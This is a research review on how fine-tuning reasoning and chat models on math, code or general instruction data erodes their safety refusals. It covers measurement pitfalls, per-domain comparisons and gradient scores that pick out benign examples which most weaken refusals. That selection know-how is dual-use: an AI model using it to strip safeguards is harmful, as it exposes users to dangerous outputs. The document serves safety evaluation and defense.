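# Math-only and mixed training data: how each affects a reasoning model's refusals

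## What is compared, and how safety loss is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. Many users then train a model further on their own examples to get something more specific from it, which is called fine-tuning. Since 2023 researchers have known that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every new example is harmless. They know much less about whether the subject of the examples matters. A model trained further only on math might lose more of its refusals than one trained on code, a blend of subjects or everyday instructions. It might also lose refusals across more kinds of harm, which needs a separate measure.

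### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and it does not reliably refuse unsafe requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests covering 44 types of harm. The base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of the requests. After the first stage of training as an assistant, the figure was 3.0%.

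That first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model sees a request with a finished answer and learns to imitate the answer word by word. A small share of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Olmo 3's recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reprints, has about 2.1 million SFT examples, and roughly 3% of them come from two safety datasets, WildGuardMix (49,373 examples) and CoCoNot (10,957). Safety data also need some helpful answers, since a model that saw only refusals might decline everything. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a mix of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and helpful answers.

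Preference tuning usually comes next. The model gets two answers to one request and learns to make the better one more likely. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model produces these pairs itself by answering each harmful prompt three times. If one attempt is a refusal and another is unsafe, the refusal becomes the "chosen" answer and the unsafe one becomes the "rejected" answer.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, their step-by-step working, before the final answer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a Think model, which writes a trace, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. They trained the Think model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem and earns a reward if a checker finds the answer correct. For math problems, the checker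 tests the final result, so the reward doesn't measure refusals.

### The first finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show the problem clearly. They write SFT as a search for the change in the model's weights, Δθ, that minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights at the start, uᵢ for a user's request, sᵢ for the standing instructions above it and aᵢ for the answer the model should imitate. If every request in the sum is harmless, nothing in it holds the old refusals in place.

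They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both current at the time, one pass of this training on Alpaca, a set of everyday requests with helpful answers. Then they tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 types of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, another general instruction set, reduced safety somewhat less in both models.

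Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One is forgetting, the loss of an earlier behavior through later training on something else. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training for the first erodes the second. They also found that safety declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other types of harm, in both models and on every harmless dataset they tried.

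Both models are long out of date, but in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in every combination of two newer open models and two instruction sets. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate of harmful responses fell after they tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They attribute the drop to safeguards inside the service. This is one reason to study the question on open models, where the experimenter controls the whole procedure.

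### What the corpora contain

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes one about Mary's garbage bill. Mary pays 10 dollars a week for each of two trash bins and 5 dollars a week for a recycling bin. Her bill for four weeks is reduced by an 18% discount, and then a 20-dollar fine is added. The model answer works through the sums in a few short lines and ends with 102.

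Competition math is harder, and its solutions are longer. A typical item might ask how many ordered pairs of positive integers (a, b) satisfy 1/a + 1/b = 1/12. It can be solved by rewriting the equation as (a − 12)(b − 12) = 144 and counting the divisors of 144, which gives 15. A code item might ask for a function that returns the longest run of equal values in a list. The answer is mostly code, and a few tests can check it.

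General instruction data are quite different. One Alpaca item is a request to describe the "live parameter update" feature of GPT-3, and the answer is a paragraph of friendly explanation that no simple checker could mark right or wrong.

Mixed reasoning sets combine several subjects and usually include traces. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenThoughts-114K, which pairs each question with a trace and an answer written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It has 89,000 math questions, 20,000 on code, 4,000 on science and 1,000 puzzles. Because this "mixed" corpus is 78% math, we would learn little about the effects of code or science data if it did as much damage as a math-only corpus.

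### Size and breadth

Write h₀(c) for the harmful-response rate on harm type c before training, meaning the share of test prompts of that type that get a harmful answer. Write h_D(c) for the rate after training on corpus D. Then:

- loss(c, D) = h_D(c) − h₀(c)
- size(D) = the mean of loss(c, D) over all harm types c
- breadth(D) = the share of harm types for which loss(c, D) exceeds sampling error, the variation that comes from testing only a limited number of prompts

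If a test has the same number of prompts of each type, as SORRY-Bench does, the size of the safety loss is the rise in the overall rate. Measuring its breadth requires separate results for each type.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. A model is tested on four harm types, with 200 prompts for each, and starts at 5% on every type.

| Harm type | Before | After corpus A | After corpus B |
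|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 5% | 43% | 17% |
| Fraud | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Hate speech | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Medical advice | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The safety loss has a size of 10 percentage points for both corpora. With 200 prompts per type, two measurements in this range can differ by roughly 6 to 8 points by chance (at the usual 95% level). The loss therefore has a breadth of one in four prompt types for corpus A and four in four for corpus B. A developer could try to repair the model trained on corpus A with more safety data on malware, but the model trained on corpus B has no single obvious prompt type to target.

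Of the two numbers, breadth depends more on the size of the test. With 30 prompts per type, as Qi and colleagues had, the margin for corpus B grows to about 15 points and its breadth drops to zero, although the model is the same. SORRY-Bench has only 10 prompts per type. Comparing the responses to each prompt before and after training helps. Testing many harm types creates the opposite problem, because a significance test that wrongly reports a rise one time in twenty will report about two false rises among 44 types. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Breadth figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their tests are of similar size.

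### What a fair test of domain must hold equal

To blame the domain for a difference, a study has to keep everything else the same. Fraser and colleagues repeat the old advice to change one variable at a time, and concede that it is harder in practice than it sounds. These are the things that tend to shift along with the domain:

- Starting model. By one safety classifier's count, the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues began with gave harmful answers to between 5.1% and 27.0% of their test prompts. A model that starts at 27% has fewer refusals left to lose.
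- Number of examples and of tokens. Fraser and colleagues cut Alpaca down to the same number of examples as Dolly. Tuning GPT-4o-mini on Dolly still cost 37.95 US dollars against 17.42 for Alpaca, because Dolly's examples contain more tokens.
- Training steps, meaning the number of times the weights change.
- Learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally did more damage, as did smaller batches (the group of examples behind each step).
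- Trace length. Traces add tokens, and they also change how the model behaves when it answers. Latif and colleagues switched the thinking mode of a small Qwen3 model on and off without any training at all, and its harmful-response rate went from 31.7% to 40.8% with thinking on.
- Source of the answers. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but had the model write its own answers, then trained it on those. The safety loss was far smaller than with the original answers.
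- Answer format, which can be a single letter, a number, a program or a paragraph.

Training on the same number of examples does not mean training for the same number of steps. Suppose a math corpus has 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each and a mixed corpus has 1,000 examples of 3,000 tokens each, because its answers include traces. Training software often fills each batch to a fixed number of tokens. With 30,000 tokens per batch, one pass over the math corpus takes 10 steps and one pass over the mixed corpus takes 100. A "same examples" test therefore gives the mixed model ten times as many updates, and if that model loses more refusals, the extra updates may be the whole reason. A "same steps" test runs both for 100 steps, so the math model trains on every problem ten times and may start to memorize them, while the mixed model trains on each of its problems once. The first test is useful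 to a developer who wants to know what to expect from 1,000 items of either kind. The second comes closer to isolating the effect of subject matter, but it adds repetition as a new difference. Filling batches by number of examples would equalize the steps, but the mixed model would still train on ten times as many tokens.

Guha and colleagues came fairly close to a clean comparison of question sources, though they were studying reasoning skill and did not measure refusals. Every run started from the same model and used 31,600 examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers. When a source had too few questions, they repeated them, so the number of distinct questions still varied, and the number of tokens presumably did too.

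Results also vary by chance between training runs, and sampling error over prompts does not account for this. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes, the harmful-response rate ranged from 73% to 82%. A gap of a few points between one math run and one code run could easily be noise.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to score a test is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count anything without one as harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored the same answers by word-matching and with GPT-3.5 as a judge. The two methods nearly agreed on the original Llama-2-7b-Chat, at 0.2% and 0% harmful. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, word-matching counted 95.3% of answers as harmful and the judge 65.8%. After training on 100 harmless-looking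 Alpaca examples selected for their similarity to harmful ones, the figures were 94.6% and 71.0%.

Some of that gap comes from the judge's strictness, since it counted only answers with the top score and marked down vague or repetitive ones. But the gap barely existed before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model can drop the stock phrases and still give no useful help, or refuse in words that are not on the list. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, avoid word-matching because it undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on their style. This is worse than random noise when comparing domains, because if math training changes the wording of refusals more than Alpaca training does, word-matching will show a difference in safety even when only the wording has changed.

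Most recent studies therefore use a language model as the judge, but these judges measure different things. SORRY-Bench includes a small model, trained on 2,640 human-labeled answers, that classifies whether an answer fulfills the request. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labels text as safe or unsafe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned a small Llama model on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and fifth pass while harmfulness fell. Whether a model appears safer after training can also depend on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, their larger Llama model appeared safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

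Judges also mislabel garbled output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions until it replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Because a single letter contains no harmful information, they recommend checking that the answers are coherent before trusting the score.

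A safety judge can also be accurate on clear cases but unreliable on harder ones. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sorted 120 plain refusals and compliances with 98.33% accuracy. Its agreement with human readers was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, on a fine-tuned model's answers to harmless requests that merely sound risky. Many of those answers only seemed to comply. A stricter prompt for the judge raised agreement to 0.81.

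Reasoning models add two complications. A reasoning trace can spell out harmful details before the final answer refuses, so Latif and colleagues judge the trace and the answer separately. The model may also reach its output limit before it answers, which is not a refusal. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model they tested, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts on one benchmark. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered its harmful-response rate from 18.3% to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more prompts.

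## Short-answer training: math, code and general instructions compared

Several groups have each tuned one aligned model separately on two or more training sets with ordinary short answers. The oldest comparison found a fairly clear ranking, in which code did the most damage and math did rather little. Later results on other models don't reproduce that ranking.

### Low-rank and full tuning

Full tuning lets training change every weight in the model. Low-rank tuning, usually by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. Where the original model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses

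W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. The rank r is small, often 16 or 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while low-rank tuning at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many.

This reduces the computing resources that low-rank tuning needs, but the tuning can still change the model substantially. The correction is limited to r independent directions, but it can grow to any size along them, and people commonly use a higher learning rate for low-rank tuning than for full tuning.

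### Five training sets on Llama 2

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) set out to repair damaged models by adding a "safety vector" to their weights. To create the damaged models, they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: the English, Chinese and Hindi versions of Alpaca; CodeAlpaca-20k, a set of programming requests; and GSM8K.

They tested each model on CatQA, their own collection of 550 harmful questions, and on three other sets of about 200 questions each. GPT-4 judged the answers. When its content filter blocked a judgment, they left that answer out of the count. These are the harmful-response rates before any repair, in percent:

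| Test (rate before tuning) | Tuning | Code | Chinese | English | Math | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (2.2) | Low-rank | 46.4 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| CatQA (2.2) | Full | 27.0 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| HarmfulQA (1.5) | Low-rank | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 |
| HarmfulQA (1.5) | Full | 13.4 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| AdversarialQA (1.5) | Low-rank | 41.1 | 41.4 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 10.3 |
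| AdversarialQA (1.5) | Full | 23.8 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| DangerousQA (1.5) | Low-rank | 8.6 | 15.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DangerousQA (1.5) | Full | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Code did more damage than math in all eight rows, although the gap on DangerousQA is small enough to be due to chance. English Alpaca did more damage than math in seven of the eight. Whether code did more damage than English Alpaca depended largely on the tuning method. It did more on all four tests under low-rank tuning, but less on three of the four under full tuning.

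How mild the effect of math data appears also depends on the tuning method. On CatQA, English Alpaca was 2 points worse than math under low-rank tuning, but with 550 questions a gap of about 5 points could arise by chance. Under full tuning, it was 21 points worse. The rate for English Alpaca was nearly the same under both methods, while the rate for math was less than half as high under full tuning as under low-rank tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues also report only one figure for each combination, with no spread across random seeds.

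### Unequal training sets

The five sets differed greatly in size. GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, including those reserved for testing. CodeAlpaca has 20,000 items and English Alpaca about 50,000. The Chinese and Hindi sets had about 100,000 each, because Bhardwaj and colleagues added 50,000 English examples to each set to preserve the model's English.

They left most training settings at the software's defaults, so the batch size and the number of passes were presumably the same throughout. In that case, the English model received about six times as many updates as the math model, and the Chinese and Hindi models about twelve times as many. The effect of math training may look mild partly because there was so little math data.

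Size can't explain the whole ranking, though. The Hindi set was about twice as large as the English one, and half of it was English, yet it did less damage on every test. Mixing in a second language doesn't explain this either, because the Chinese set had the same design and did about as much damage as the English one, or more, in most rows. The Hindi data came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, which might have helped. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't train on the cleaned English version at the same size, which would be needed to test this.

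As its name suggests, CodeAlpaca follows Alpaca's pattern of requests and helpful answers, which GSM8K's word problems do not. The code and math sets therefore differ in format as well as subject, and a set of bare programming puzzles might have given a different result.

The complete GSM8K set did less harm to Llama-2-7b-Chat than the complete Alpaca set, but the ranking can reverse when the number of examples is equal. He and colleagues trained the model on just 100 random GSM8K problems and measured 41% harmful answers, a much higher rate than with random selections from their other datasets. Math may therefore have been more damaging per example for this model.

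### The same five domains on other models

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, reused the five domains with different models, applying low-rank tuning to WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and full tuning to TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat. Neither model was safe to begin with, and the makers of WizardLM-7B-Uncensored had filtered moralizing answers out of its training data. Yi and colleagues therefore gave both models preference tuning on 50,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers before tuning them on the five domains.

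GPT-3.5 compared each answer with one from the original base model and picked the more harmless of the two, or called a tie. The resulting score is relative to the base model and isn't a harmful-response rate. A higher score means a safer model, and a score below zero means the base model won more often.

| Model and tuning | Test (score before tuning) | Code | Chinese | English | Math | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
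| WizardLM, low-rank | CatQA (76.2) | 44.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 25.5 |
| WizardLM, low-rank | BeaverTails (52.8) | −4.3 | 24.8 | 31.4 | −19.6 | 8.6 |
| TinyLlama, full | CatQA (33.8) | 11.1 | 22.9 | 32.1 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| TinyLlama, full | BeaverTails (46.8) | 16.4 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 25.2 | 33.9 |

On CatQA, WizardLM was safest after tuning on code and least safe after tuning on Hindi. This is nearly the reverse of the order for Llama 2, which was tuned with the same method and tested on questions from CatQA. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions, the same WizardLM models ranked in a different order, and the math-tuned model was the least safe of the five by a wide margin. TinyLlama lost the most safety from tuning on code on both tests, and hardly any from English Alpaca on CatQA.

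These results are weaker evidence than the Llama 2 ones. Yi and colleagues used only 110 questions from CatQA and 140 from BeaverTails, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. They also gave their starting models brief safety training themselves, rather than the longer process used for a commercial chat model. But the same two tuned models, one trained on English and the other on math, were level on one test and 51 points apart on the other. That difference is too large to attribute to a small sample, so the choice of harmful questions can determine which domain looks worse.

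### Newer models

In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Asif and Amiri proposed a tuning method that protects the parts of a model's internal activations associated with refusal. Their baselines are more useful here than the method itself. They applied plain low-rank tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, on MedQA (medical questions) and on OpenOrca (general instructions), then measured how often it answered harmful requests. The table also includes their one GSM8K run on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. All figures are percentages.

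| Model | Training set | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 35.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenOrca | 37.0 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 42.0 | 39.0 | 46.0 |

The Llama model's rate was 7% before training. Afterward it averaged 36.3% for math, 35.3% for medicine and 37.0% for general instructions, so all three domains did serious and nearly equal damage. The differences between them are well within the margin of about 6 points that a test with 500 prompts would have. The severity of the answers hardly differed either. On AdvBench, the share with the top harmfulness rating was 42% after GSM8K, 42% after MedQA and 44% after OpenOrca. Switching from Llama to Gemma, with both trained on GSM8K, made a bigger difference than switching domains.

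This is weaker evidence that the domain doesn't matter than it first appears. Asif and Amiri don't report the number of harmless examples in each run or the spread across seeds. The MedQA rate is also exactly one point below the GSM8K rate on all three tests, a more regular gap than separate training runs would normally produce. The comparison would be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

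Heimann and Jacob describe their training runs in much more detail. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 GSM8K problems for one pass, using low-rank tuning at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002. They used five seeds and drew a new set of 2,000 problems for each, so the spread in results reflects both the choice of problems and the randomness of training. The test had 420 harmful prompts: 200 from XSTest, 120 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

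Before training, the model refused 95.5% of the harmful prompts. Afterwards it refused 81.0%, with a spread of 1.7 points across seeds. This 14.5-point fall is more than eight times the spread, so there is little doubt that a small amount of grade-school math weakened this model's refusals. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.2% to 68.4%.

They also tested both models on 350 harmless prompts, most of which merely sound dangerous. The untuned model wrongly refused 19.8% of them, and the tuned model 7.3%. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts shrank only slightly, from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points. Math training seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general, without much affecting its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the comparisons above report results only for harmful prompts, which aren't enough to detect this pattern.

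The Qwen runs cover only one domain, so they don't compare domains. But Heimann and Jacob also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on GSM8K and Alpaca, using the same recipe. It refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after GSM8K and 49.6% after Alpaca. They don't report how much these two results vary across seeds, but the 48-point gap is far larger than the variation among their Qwen runs. This comparison of math and general instructions probably comes closest to changing only the data, but Alpaca's answers differ from GSM8K's in style and format as well as subject.

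Training on the same math problems affected two models of about the same size quite differently. The Qwen model's refusal rate fell by 14.5 percentage points, while the Llama model's can't have fallen by more than 2.2, since it was still 97.8% afterwards.

### The effect of longer training

Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept their training sets closer in size than Bhardwaj and colleagues did. The sets had about 15,000 Alpaca items, 8,500 from GSM8K, 10,000 science questions with reasoning, 7,800 multiple-choice science questions and 10,700 yes-or-no reading questions. They tuned four models on each set with four low-rank configurations, saved the model after each of five training passes, and tested every saved version on 1,840 harmful prompts.

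Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8B models were about as safe as before, and the 4B Qwen model was safer. Misjudged one-letter answers explain some of the change in the Qwen models, though not after training on GSM8K. Because safety fell and then recovered, stopping every run after one pass could rank the domains differently than stopping after five. Accuracy on the training task was usually highest at the end, so most users would keep the last version.

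These results are hard to reconcile with those of Asif and Amiri. Both groups applied low-rank tuning to Llama-3.1-8B using GSM8K. One found harmful-response rates of 34% to 39%, up from 7% before tuning, and the other found an 8B model back near its starting level after five passes. They used different test prompts, and probably different learning rates and amounts of training. Whatever the cause, the two groups' math results differ far more than the domains do in either set of low-rank runs on Llama-2 or Llama-3.1 that compares math with general instructions.

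### Whether any ordering holds

In the older work, the most consistent difference is between code and math. Training on code did more damage than training on math to Llama 2 on all four tests under both tuning methods, and to TinyLlama on both of its tests. It did less damage to the WizardLM model on both of that model's tests. In every case, the code set was more than twice the size of the math set. None of the 2026 comparisons described here includes code, so there is no good reason to assume that the pattern holds for current models.

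Whether math or general instructions weaken refusals more depends heavily on the model. In the runs on Llama chat models with thousands of examples or a complete dataset, math was never clearly worse than general instructions, and sometimes it was far better. Math was worse in the 100-example result from He and colleagues, in the TinyLlama scores, and in one of the two WizardLM tests. A developer using a recent Llama model might reasonably guess that GSM8K is no riskier than Alpaca, but the evidence doesn't support a guess about how much safer it is, or about other model families.

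Dataset size and tuning method are also hard to separate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on just 100 harmless examples could raise models' rate of harmful answers from almost zero to as high as 85.7%. Low-rank tuning reduced this early loss of safety, but protected less as the training set grew. This suggests that low-rank tuning should have kept the model safer than full tuning on the small math set in the Llama 2 experiment, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found that math was much safer under full tuning. Different learning rates could explain the conflict, but no one has tested the five domains at several sizes under both methods.

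Random variation is a smaller worry than any of this. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after training on the same three tasks in the same order, a Mistral model had a harmful-response rate of 75.3% and a Llama model had a rate of 41.0%. Across three seeds, the standard deviations were 1.3 points for the Mistral model and 2.5 for the Llama model. Part of the 34-point gap probably comes from the starting models, because the Mistral model refused less before this training.

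Training Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K weakened its refusals far less than training it on Alpaca with the same recipe. GSM8K covers only math, while Alpaca covers many subjects, so this result suggests that narrow data does not by itself weaken a model's refusals.

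## Which individual training examples weaken refusals

Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to 53.4% of test requests after training on one set of 100 GSM8K problems, but to only 19.4% after training on another. Both sets are grade-school math, so the domain can't explain the gap. Several groups have therefore looked for the cause in individual examples, and their methods lead to conflicting expectations about how math data affects refusals.

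### Scoring an example by its gradient

Each training step changes the model's weights slightly. The gradient of an example gives, for each weight, how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the example. He and colleagues, who ran the GSM8K experiment, used gradients to predict which harmless examples would make a model more likely to give harmful answers.

Write ℓ(z; θ) for the error on example z when the model has weights θ. One training step on z, with learning rate η, gives new weights

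θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

If the step is small, the error on some other example z′ falls by about

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose z is a math problem with its solution and z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer. A training step on the math problem makes the harmful answer more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

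He and colleagues made some changes to this formula. They scaled all gradients to the same length, because the raw version favored short examples. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is answering or refusing. Finally, they compared each example with two reference points. One was the average gradient of ten harmful requests with harmful answers, g_harm. The other was the average gradient of the same requests with refusals, g_safe. The score is

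score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

The second term matters. Ranking Alpaca by similarity to harmful answers alone failed to identify the examples that most weaken refusals. Training on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave a harmful-response rate of 46.6%, while training on the 100 lowest-ranked gave 53.1%. The second term probably helps because a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share features such as their topic, and subtracting one similarity from the other removes the shared part.

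They then trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time, for five passes, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. These are the harmful-response rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs in parentheses:

| Source of the 100 examples | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5 (5.5) | 13.0 (8.6) | 3.8 (1.3) |
| Dolly | 53.3 (17.4) | 8.2 (5.0) | 17.5 (12.0) |
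| GSM8K | 53.4 (4.0) | 41.0 (17.5) | 19.4 (16.0) |

The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples weakened refusals about twice as much as one pass over the full dataset, which gave 34.6%. The ranking is less reliable at the bottom. Dolly's lowest-scoring examples weakened refusals as much as random ones did, and possibly more.

Examples that weakened one model's refusals also tended to weaken those of other models. He et al. used the gradients of Llama-2-7b-Chat to pick 100 Alpaca examples, then trained a Llama 3 model and a Gemma model on them. The Llama 3 model's harmful-response rate was 43.3%, compared with 25.9% when it was trained on random examples. For the Gemma model, the rates were 48.8% and 34.2%.

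### Why math and lists rank high within Alpaca

He and colleagues found many list requests and math problems among the highest-scoring Alpaca examples, and the mix depended on which harmful examples they used as the reference. With ten requests about illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the top 100 were requests for a list. With ten hate-speech requests, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit conversions. One of these is a request for the sum of 2 and 6, and the whole answer is "8."

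To check that format mattered, the researchers randomly drew 100 lists and 100 math items from Alpaca, using phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to find them. The harmful-response rate was 39.4% after training on the lists and 56.3% after training on the math items, compared with 13.0% for random Alpaca examples. Rewriting the answers to 100 random examples as numbered or bulleted lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Because the questions stayed the same, subject matter is unlikely to explain the increase.

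He and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the ranking. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity to gradients from harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random selections. These values are small, but five random samples varied by only about 0.003, so the difference in sign is probably real. They also suspect that the opening words matter. Refusals tend to begin with an apology, and an example that begins with "1." or with a number trains the model to open differently. But most of Alpaca's other answers don't begin with an apology either, so this can't be the full reason that math ranks above them.

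### Screening a math set

A developer could use these scores to screen training data by computing one gradient per example, ranking the examples, dropping those with the highest scores and training on the rest. The GSM8K experiment comes closest to testing this on math. Training on random problems led to 41.0% harmful answers, compared with 19.4% for the lowest-scoring problems, but both figures varied widely between runs, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring problems is much more certain.

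Screening is only worthwhile if the remaining problems still teach math. The untrained model solved 18.4% of 500 GSM8K test questions. It solved 21.0% after training on random problems, 21.0% after the highest-scoring ones and 19.2% after the lowest-scoring ones. He et al. take this as a sign that the safer problems are about as useful. But with 500 questions, differences of up to 5 points can arise by chance, so none of the three selections clearly taught the model anything. A convincing trial would need a few thousand problems and a model that clearly improves.

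The choice of score also matters. He and colleagues tried one that takes less compute because it needs no gradients. It compares the model's internal activations at the end of each answer with those for harmful examples. It worked well on Alpaca, where the 100 examples it ranked most dangerous gave a rate of 71.0%. On GSM8K, it would have led a developer to remove the wrong problems, because the 100 it ranked most dangerous gave a rate of 18.3%, while those it ranked safest gave 47.3%.

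The gradient score is also limited because it describes only the first step of training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights throughout training on harmless data and describes a drift toward dangerous directions that builds up step by step. An example with a small effect at the start could therefore matter more later.

Scaling all gradients to the same length also discards their size, which may matter. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that training on examples with large gradients reduced safety more than training on examples with moderate ones, and pushed models back toward their pretrained behavior. A gradient tends to be large when the model assigned the given answer a low probability. This would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that models lose much less safety when they train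 on answers they wrote themselves. If this explanation is right, the risk of a math set depends on how far its solutions are from what the model would have written.

### Similarity to the original safety data

An alternative measure compares later training data with the data that taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed that refusals are fragile when the two are similar. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own safe models from base models.

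They started with Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training, and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a set of refusals. The refusals came from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with answers by Llama-2-7b-Chat. For each example in this pool, they used the internal activations of a model that had not been trained on safety data to compute the example's average similarity to the data they planned to fine-tune on later, such as Alpaca. They then built one model with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, one with the 5,000 least similar, and one with 5,000 random ones. They fine-tuned all three on the later data and measured how often they gave harmful answers. They repeated this with other models, and with 1,000 safety examples instead of 5,000.

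The four later datasets were Alpaca, SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries), 100 list examples from Alpaca and 100 openly harmful examples. These are the harmful-response rates for the two harmless full-size datasets, in percent:

| Model | Later training | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
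| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Most of these gaps are small. The percentages move in steps of a third of a point, which implies a test of about 300 prompts. Gaps of 7 or 8 points could arise by chance on a test that size. But the model with the least similar safety examples ended up safer in 31 of 32 comparisons, across four models, four datasets and two amounts of safety data.

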